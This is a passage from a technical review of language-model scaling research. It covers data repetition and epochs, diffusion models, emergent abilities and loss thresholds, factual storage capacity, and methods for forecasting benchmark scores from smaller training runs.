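The two approaches can disagree about whether repetition helps. Suppose Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, read its 1.4 trillion tokens 100 times. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, predicts that this would lower the loss by 0.05 nats. Adding the simpler overfitting term to the same coefficients gives a rise of 0.05 nats with the usual weight decay and a fall of 0.03 with the strong setting. The four-constant version predicts a rise of more than 11 nats, which would make the model worse than random guessing. Lovelace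 and colleagues fitted their laws to models with at most 1 billion parameters, trained for at most 16 epochs, and none of these forecasts can be trusted so far outside that range.

Closer to that range, the law gives useful advice. Once compute passes a certain threshold, it recommends a larger model and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the models that three different laws recommended for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP:

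| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

With half as much compute, following the Chinchilla recommendation had given 18.95, so doubling the compute made the result worse. This can also happen under the new law. When the team followed it with 250 million tokens and the usual weight decay, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP raised perplexity from 22.91 to 23.13. With weight decay at 1.0, the same increase in compute lowered perplexity from 21.66 to 20.34.

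Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, adding epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this advice to coefficients that the earlier team took from the 2022 Chinchilla data, which explained only 71% of the variation in that team's own runs without repetition. With coefficients fitted to those runs, the earlier formula also gives larger models as the better choice. This doesn't entirely settle the matter, because Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice. On 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters and more epochs performed better than one sized by the Chinchilla law.

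Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, avoid predictions worse than random guessing by building a maximum into the formula:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When h is small, the formula is close to the Chinchilla law with an extra term for overfitting. That term depends on model size and the amount of distinct text but not on the number of epochs, because Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss reached during training. They assume, in effect, that the developer stops training before overfitting sets in. Lovelace and colleagues instead measure loss at the end of training.

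In this law, extra epochs never hurt, but a model can still be too large for its text. Even with unlimited compute, the best size is the one at which

αa/N^α = γcN^γ/U^δ,

and any larger model does worse. Kim and colleagues found no such size, probably because they adjusted weight decay for each model, while Bryant and Liu's law applies to one set of training choices at a time. Its forecasts are good within that limit. On five published collections of language-model runs, it predicted runs with more compute or more text better than the competing formulas did.

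Bryant and Liu also work out how to divide a fixed budget between text and compute. As text becomes more expensive, the best plan is to buy less of it and train a smaller model for more epochs. In their example, a thousandfold rise in the price of text relative to compute shrinks the best model from 4.4 billion to 210 million parameters and raises the number of epochs from about 3 to 1,250. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so only the direction of the change is informative. Their advice differs from Lovelace and colleagues' because Lovelace and colleagues keep the text fixed and add compute, while Bryant and Liu keep the budget fixed and raise the price of text.

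Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, resolve another apparent conflict, over whether large models tolerate less repetition. They compared repeated text directly with fresh text in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 87–102% as much as new ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

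epochs. This is between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300, where D again includes repeats. Heavily overtrained models should therefore tolerate more repetition, though nobody has checked the formula at the thousands of tokens per parameter that small commercial models now use.

In separate runs with a fixed 1 billion tokens of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. It is lower for large models only when they have less distinct text per parameter.

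Chai and Xiong also found that, for a fixed text, extra compute eventually stops helping. With 500 million tokens, their fitted law gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and any further compute makes the model worse. Yet Kim and colleagues used less than half as much text, and their loss was still falling at 1.4 billion parameters. The two teams used different text and optimizers, but another important difference is that only Chai and Xiong kept one training recipe throughout. So when extra compute stops helping depends on the recipe as well as the text.

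How a developer repeats the text matters too. Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they repeated one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next than when they spread the repetitions out. Developers often repeat only their best documents. Liu and colleagues compared two 850-million-parameter models, one trained on the top 5% of documents about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two improved equally fast at first, but the model with more repetition ended with a higher loss.

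### Learning to fill in hidden words

Changing what the model learns to predict can also get more out of the same text. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Different tokens are hidden each time a passage is repeated, so each repetition gives the model a new prediction task.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens for 480 epochs. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 33% on MMLU. An ordinary model scored 41% and 29%. The gain on HellaSwag is large, but the MMLU score is still weak, since guessing would give 25% on either test. In another comparison, a diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens did about as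 well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion.

Part of the diffusion model's advantage comes from randomly hiding tokens. When Ni and colleagues hid 10% of the input tokens from an ordinary model, or switched off random parts of its network during training, its scores improved but stayed below the diffusion model's. Diffusion also did better in a larger experiment, with 10 billion tokens of Python code and about 150 epochs. However, that experiment used the usual weight decay of 0.1, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain against ordinary models trained with Kim and colleagues' methods.

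Ni and colleagues relied on test scores because loss is calculated differently for the two kinds of model. Scores can also keep improving after loss starts to rise. When an ordinary model was trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens, its loss on new text rose, but it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident mistakes on a few tokens can raise the average loss without changing which answer the model ranks highest.

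Too much repetition can reduce accuracy. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) continued training an existing model on a mixture that included 100 million tokens of mathematics. The model's accuracy in mathematics peaked after about 50 epochs of that text and then fell sharply. Loss stayed near zero on predictable tokens but rose on less predictable ones, which often carry the important steps of an argument. Hiding some of the predictable tokens later in training delayed the decline.

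Diffusion models need far more compute to get this extra value from their text. Ni and colleagues estimate that they take over 100 times as much training compute as ordinary models to reach their best performance. Generating text usually takes more compute too. Diffusion models also eventually overfit. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, their loss rose again when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough. The rise came later with more unique text and earlier with a larger model.

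## Whether new abilities appear when loss falls below a threshold

On many tests, a model's scores rise steadily as its loss falls, but on some they stay at the level of guessing for a long time and then start to climb. If the abilities behind these late gains each appear at a particular loss, longer training will give a small model every such ability whose threshold it can reach, and no others. Experiments mostly fit this hypothesis when the models are trained on the same text. They fit it less well when the training text differs, or for factual knowledge, which seems to depend on model size as well as loss.

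### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Because the smaller models do no better than guessing, extrapolating their scores does not predict the ability.

One example is an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, which covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens. The models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, which took at most 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, scored close to zero. The 13-billion-parameter model took about twice as much compute and scored far higher. In Google's LaMDA family, scores jumped only at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP.

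The smallest GPT-3 model could not do the arithmetic, even though it was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter (m = 120). But all eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones also had lower loss, and we cannot tell from the scores whether size or loss made the difference.

Wei and colleagues stressed that the size at which an ability appears can also change. In their data, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, now does far better than guessing on the harder MMLU-Pro.

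### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p^10, while the average number of wrong tokens is 10 × (1 − p):

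| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the all-or-nothing score, but raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

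Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the small models got some answers completely right. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

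The objection is more about predictability than usefulness. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the user does see a jump in ability, but someone tracking per-token accuracy could have predicted it.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On three BIG-bench tasks that required written answers, scores still jumped under measures that give partial credit. This reply is fairly weak because Schaeffer and colleagues class one of those measures, ROUGE, as nonlinear or discontinuous too. Multiple-choice tests are harder for the objection to explain, since they have no long answers in which small errors can add up. In three such tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options moved together in smaller models and separated only in larger ones. The probability a model gives to the right answer can therefore keep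 rising without the model getting any better at choosing it.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, make a similar point about the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model does better than chance, so a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is no sign of a growing ability, and only scores below 0.75 count. By this standard, Du and colleagues' own models still showed a threshold on two collections of exam questions, as they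 did when the probability of the correct option was measured directly.

The scoring objection thus explains long exact answers, such as arithmetic, better than it explains multiple-choice exams.

### Ability plotted against loss

Du and colleagues separated loss from size by training models of many sizes on different amounts of the same text, a mixture of English and Chinese. The three main models covered a wide range of ratios:

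| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 100 |
| 6 billion | 3 trillion | 500 | 25 |
| 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | 78 | 4 |

They tested each model about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions, six in each language, and plotted the scores against training loss. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

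Scores rose steadily from the start on eight of the sets, including those for trivia, reading comprehension and common sense. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

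On every test set, models of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained for longer scored about as well as a larger one trained for less time if their losses were equal. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

They found much the same pattern in published results for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. The only exception was the largest model, which early in training did worse than smaller models at the same loss. They suspect that Meta smoothed the curves, which would distort the earliest points most.

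It is less clear why four such different tests share a threshold. The multiple-choice format cannot be the whole reason, because RACE, a reading test in nearly the same format as MMLU, had no threshold. Du and colleagues think a test's difficulty determines whether it has one. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their experiment, because loss depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens.

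### What a loss threshold would mean for overtraining

If loss alone decides which abilities a model has, the Chinchilla formula gives the smallest model that can ever acquire one. Call the threshold η. A model can reach it only if its size floor, E + A/N^α, lies below η, so it needs more than

N = (A / (η − E))^(1/α)

parameters. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected coefficients, some purely illustrative thresholds give these sizes:

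| Threshold (nats) | Smallest model, with unlimited text | Compute-optimal model | Text needed by an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.8 billion | 5.6 billion | 85 billion tokens |
| 2.1 | 2.0 billion | 13 billion | 500 billion tokens |
| 2.0 | 6.9 billion | 47 billion | 400 trillion tokens |
| 1.9 | 67 billion | 460 billion | out of reach |

Overtraining would then give a small model the abilities of a compute-optimal model up to about seven times its size, though most of these would appear early in the overtraining. By the same law, Llama 3 8B is already within about 0.03 nats of the lowest loss a model of its size can reach, so more text, however much, could add only abilities whose thresholds lie in that gap. If a larger compute budget is instead divided optimally between model size and text, loss can keep falling until it approaches the irreducible loss E.

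The exact boundary is as uncertain as the floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, an 8-billion-parameter model could reach even the last threshold in the table. The formula also doesn't show that any new abilities would appear at lower losses, and Du and colleagues warn that new tipping points may not appear at larger scales.

### The same loss from different text

Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed, and later work suggests that this was essential. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints of models that differed in text, size, design and training settings. They related a model's loss on ordinary text, L_text, to its loss on the correct answers to test questions, L_task:

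L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task.

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model could reach on each kind of material, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The curve hardly moved with changes in the model's size or a switch from a transformer, the usual design for language models, to Mamba, a quite different design. Changing the training text moved it a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly.

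This supports Du and colleagues' finding about model size, but only for models trained on the same text. The evidence also concerns losses rather than scores. On one set of science questions, the Mamba model never did better than guessing, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the formula closely.

An older comparison provides similar evidence. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM had used less compute than either. If all three had been trained on the same text, the corrected Chinchilla law would predict a slightly lower loss for PaLM than for GPT-3, but a slightly higher one than for LaMDA. Loss could therefore explain PaLM's lead over GPT-3 but not its lead over LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from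 better training text, with more code and more languages, and from differences in design.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results and found that scores, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

### How many facts a model can store

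Factual knowledge gives a more specific reason to doubt that loss alone is enough to predict a model's abilities. A rare fact affects so few tokens that learning it hardly changes the average loss, but storing it still takes up some of the model's capacity.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much factual knowledge models store by training them on biographies of invented people. Every birthday, employer and university was chosen at random, so the researchers could calculate how much information the biographies contained and how much of it a model had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, almost regardless of their size and design, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

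By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But the model also has to see each fact often enough, and other text can interfere with learning it. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless biographies, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without those biographies. With 1,000 exposures, the drop was only a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a good source, reduced the twentyfold drop to twofold.

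These results suggest that with ten times more text of the same kind, a model would see each fact 1,000 times instead of 100 and store roughly twice as much. Allen-Zhu and Li expect little further gain after that. Liquid AI's 350-million-parameter model would have room for about 700 million bits, or 88 megabytes. This limit may help explain why its MMLU-Pro score hardly rose with much longer training.

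The figure of 2 bits depends on what the model is storing and how researchers measure it:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| The same as the first row, with every parameter then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Random data | 3.6 |
| Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the value for random data, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives the one for random labels. In all three projects, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the conclusion that small models can store fewer facts does not depend on the exact constant.

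A model's capacity becomes a serious constraint when it has to memorise a very large body of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model with about 1 trillion parameters and 100 epochs of training.

Running out of storage can also change what a model learns. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised their training text until they were full, and then memorised less of it as they began to generalise. That could look like a reason to expect new abilities from very long training, but the timing does not fit. At a loss of 2 nats, each token carries about 2.9 bits of information that the model could not predict. A model with room for 3.6 bits per parameter would therefore be full after little more than one token per parameter, far below even the Chinchilla ratio. (Sudden generalisation long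 after a model has memorised its training examples, known as grokking, is a separate question.)

### Recall and reasoning

If storing facts takes parameters, the best balance between model size and training text should depend on what the model is for. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss on answers to knowledge questions and the size with the lowest loss on computer code, their stand-in for reasoning. Compared with the usual optimum, the best models for knowledge were larger and trained on less text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more.

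Their training text contained about three times as much knowledge-rich material as code, which might have caused the difference. To check, they varied the share of each at the smallest budget. More code in the training text raised the best model size for code, but knowledge still needed more parameters than code when each had the same share. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, because a single rule can cover many lines of code.

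This is hard to reconcile with the idea that loss alone determines a model's abilities. For a fixed compute budget, a model somewhat smaller than the optimum and one somewhat larger can have the same loss on ordinary text. If factual recall and code have different optimal model sizes, the larger model should be better at recalling facts and the smaller one, which is trained for longer, should be better at code. Yet Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored alike on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

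The two results may be compatible if the effect is small. Roberts and colleagues found the preference for larger models strongest at low budgets, and their measure, the loss on each answer, can detect differences too small to see in a plot of scores. Changing the test material moved the estimated best model size by more than 30% at their smallest budget and by just over 10% at the three largest. Overtrained models can be much further from the optimal size. Llama 3 8B is nearly ten times smaller than the optimum for its budget, so a difference that is modest near the optimum could be large for a model like this. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, and a lower loss on a program does not guarantee that it runs.

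### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes in both directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time, at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Wu and Lo saw similar patterns, to varying degrees, on five BIG-bench tasks.

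One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from", according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct choice is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave it an average probability of 18%, which is below chance, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model does worse than chance here if it has learned to answer questions but not to notice the negation.

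The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may exaggerate the pattern. They rated a question as hard if models below the threshold did badly on it, then plotted the performance of those same models. The weakest models spread their probability almost evenly over the options. As models become more confident, the questions they happen to get confidently wrong will end up in the hard group, and those they get confidently right in the easy group. The two groups would then move apart even if the questions did not differ systematically. Sorting would not explain why performance on the hard questions later recovers, and Wu and Lo's account fits that recovery better.

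Their results also bear on the dispute over scoring. When they used a smooth measure based on the probability of the correct option, the jump disappeared on a set of questions in Persian but remained on MMLU and arithmetic.

### The role of chance

Researchers still disagree about whether new abilities appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection to all-or-nothing scores but still reports abrupt changes in continuous measures of what happens inside small models. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes another kind of jump that remains under smooth measures, in which some identical training runs succeed and others fail.

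In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied these splits by repeating the same training many times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training text. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models always failed. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded while others still failed, and the share of successes then rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably have seen a single sharp jump, at a larger size than the smallest that could do the task.

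They found the same split in a real language model. They replaced the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million parameters, with random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all runs scored close to zero because the models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all runs reached roughly the guessing level. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached it with only 10% MMLU questions.

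The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, but the loss on the training text put all 80 runs in a single smooth cluster. Models of the same size, trained on the same text to nearly the same loss, had therefore learned different things. The ability was mostly answering in the right format, and retraining a damaged model only approximates training one from scratch. Even so, the result is a direct exception to the rule that equal loss means equal ability. Du and colleagues could not have detected it because they trained one model for each setting.

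For a small model near the minimum size for some ability, a loss threshold may therefore be better understood as a range in which success becomes more likely. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of relevant examples in the training mixture increased the odds of success, much as using a larger model did. They did not vary the length of training, so they did not test whether overtraining has the same effect.

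## Predicting test scores from smaller training runs

Developers want to predict a model's test scores before paying to train it. The usual method is to predict the model's loss, then convert the loss into a score. This works well for average scores across many tests if small models already beat guessing on those tests. It is much less reliable for single tests, and it does little to predict abilities that small models lack entirely.

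### Turning loss into a score

Gadre and colleagues started from their formula for loss, which takes account of both compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters. They then fitted a second curve from loss to test results:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL).

Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over a set of tests. ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly errors fall as the loss falls. Equal drops in loss multiply the gap between ε and Err by the same factor. If γ were 2, for example, each drop of 0.1 nats would make the gap 22% larger.

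Together, the two formulas imply that a model with N parameters cannot get its error rate below ε − k × exp(−γ(E + A/N^α)), because its size limits how low its loss can go.

The team fitted the second curve to the five small runs from their loss forecast plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They predicted the average error on 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. That model took 20 times as much compute as the six runs combined, and the forecast was within 1 percentage point of the actual error. For a heavily overtrained model (1.4 billion parameters, 640 tokens per parameter), the predicted error rate was off by 3.6% in relative terms.

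Forecasting test scores requires larger trial runs than forecasting loss. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the relative error of the score forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter model from 0.05% to 10.6%.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept only those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models beat chance by 10 points. This was a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it removes the tasks on which a new ability might emerge, such as MMLU. The team found that including such tasks did not spoil the forecasts, but scores are easy to predict when every model is still guessing, and they don't show when performance will start to rise.

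Meta used a different second step for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it first used small compute-optimal models to relate training compute to the loss on the correct answers to the test questions. It then related that loss to accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near the guessing level and again near the top. The small models were each trained with at most 10^22 FLOP, and the 405-billion-parameter model with 3,800 times as much. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

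Meta fitted the sigmoid to its finished Llama 2 models as well as to the small runs. The Llama 2 models had used far more compute, so the upper part of the curve was better known than this impressive range suggests. Without stronger models to fit, a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate, because scores from its flat lower part hardly constrain where the rise begins. The forecast was also for a model near the compute-optimal ratio, so it did not test the method on overtrained models.

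### Why single tests are harder

Gadre and colleagues' forecasts for individual tests were far worse than their forecast for the average. The table gives the error in the predicted error rate, as a percentage of its true value, for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on each of three text collections:

| Test | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 29.0 | 5.2 | 26.1 |
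| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 15.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 16.8 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag, continuing a passage | 79.6 | 25.7 | 82.0 |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.9 |

An average can be accurate when its parts are not, because overestimates on some tests cancel underestimates on others.

Lourie and colleagues' finding that only 39% of tasks scale predictably comes from the same experiments. Of the 46 tasks, 18 improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or rose abruptly. Scores that rose abruptly may still follow a sigmoid, so some of the tasks counted as unpredictable may just be hard to extrapolate from the bottom of the curve.

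Some of the irregularity comes from the tests rather than the models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved steadily for another team, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team found no trend, probably because its models' losses covered too narrow a range.

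Tests with few questions also add noise. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) dropped COPA, a test of cause and effect, because it has only 100 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of 4.8 points. It also dropped BoolQ, where accuracy fell as compute rose. Gadre and colleagues' 17 tests include both.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a more basic problem with multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Suppose three models of increasing size give these probabilities to the four possible answers to a question, with the rest going to text that is not among the options:

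| Model | Right answer | Wrong answers | Loss on right answer (nats) | Right answer's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.9 | 40% | correct |
| Medium | 10% | 12%, 2%, 1% | 2.3 | 40% | wrong |
| Large | 30% | 15%, 3%, 2% | 1.2 | 60% | correct |

The loss on the right answer falls steadily, and a scaling law could predict it well. But the medium model gets the question wrong because one wrong answer has gained probability even faster. The right answer has 40% of the total probability on the answer choices in both the small and medium models, so this share does not determine the result either. Only a share above 50% guarantees a correct answer.

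The study measured how closely five model families' results on each question tracked compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Only about 40% of questions exceeded 0.75 when the measure was the right answer's share of the probability given to the available options, and correlations with accuracy were weaker still. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the lost predictability.

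Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change an answer from right to wrong, and changes on other questions may not cancel this out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. Right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, but at a given probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. It is still unknown whether such detailed forecasts would work.

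### Predicting scores directly from compute

Another approach leaves out loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where C is training compute and Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. A and α differ from test to test.

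This simple formula can produce what looks like a sudden jump. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, it replaces the score Q with its square root. A model that starts at 0.001% then goes to 0.3%, 5.6%, 24%, 49% and 70%. On a test with 100 questions, the first two scores would usually both appear as zero.

The law was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted scores on 12 tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error was 2 percentage points, but its error on the GSM8K math problems was 5.6 points. In a comparison that seems to cover only the multiple-choice tests, its relative error averaged 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step magnifies.

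For different ratios of tokens to parameters, the team used a formula like Chinchilla's:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

They held out the runs with the most compute and all runs at 160 tokens per parameter (m = 8), then predicted their scores with an average relative error of 6.4%. The formula has no irreducible term, so it implies that a large enough model trained on enough text would get every question right. But it limits the score of a model of fixed size to exp(−A/N^α). If the formula's two terms are equal, unlimited text halves −ln Q, so a model that scores 50% can reach at most 71%. Nobody has checked this limit in very long runs.

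The direct method is no better at predicting abilities that have not yet appeared. To forecast from compute, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to scores at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also found that each test has a minimum amount of compute below which the fits are unreliable. When they trained on general web text alone, scores on code and math stayed near chance, although scores on general knowledge scaled smoothly.

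### Finding an ability before the score moves

If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, an ordinary test will almost certainly record a score of zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such low success rates by sampling answers until one or two were correct. If the second success comes on the 40,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%. If a question was too hard, they stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

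With this method, small models that seemed to have no ability showed steady progress. The team trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted the largest model's success rate on programming problems to within 0.05%. Their formula has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' direct law, but uses model size in place of compute. They derived it by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a correct answer, assuming that the loss on each token falls at the same rate.

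On some tasks, success rates rose smoothly but accelerated relative to the formula, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will soon be right by luck.

Repeated sampling has practical limits too. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts from dozens to hundreds of samples, partly by drawing more samples for the hardest problems. The study could not measure single-attempt success rates below 1 in 10,000, and according to the paper, leading laboratories need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

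Fine-tuning offers another early sign. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training a model briefly on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss than it otherwise would, and that more training examples move the threshold further. They described the threshold η as a function of the number of examples n:

η(n) = c + K × (ln n)^a.

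They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, fitted c, K and a, then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. This gave a forecast of the loss at which an untuned model will start to beat chance. They checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on the same text.

On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. By gradually removing the best checkpoints, the team also measured how early the forecast would have worked:

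| Test | Compute of the first successful model, relative to the best model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K, math word problems | 3.9 |
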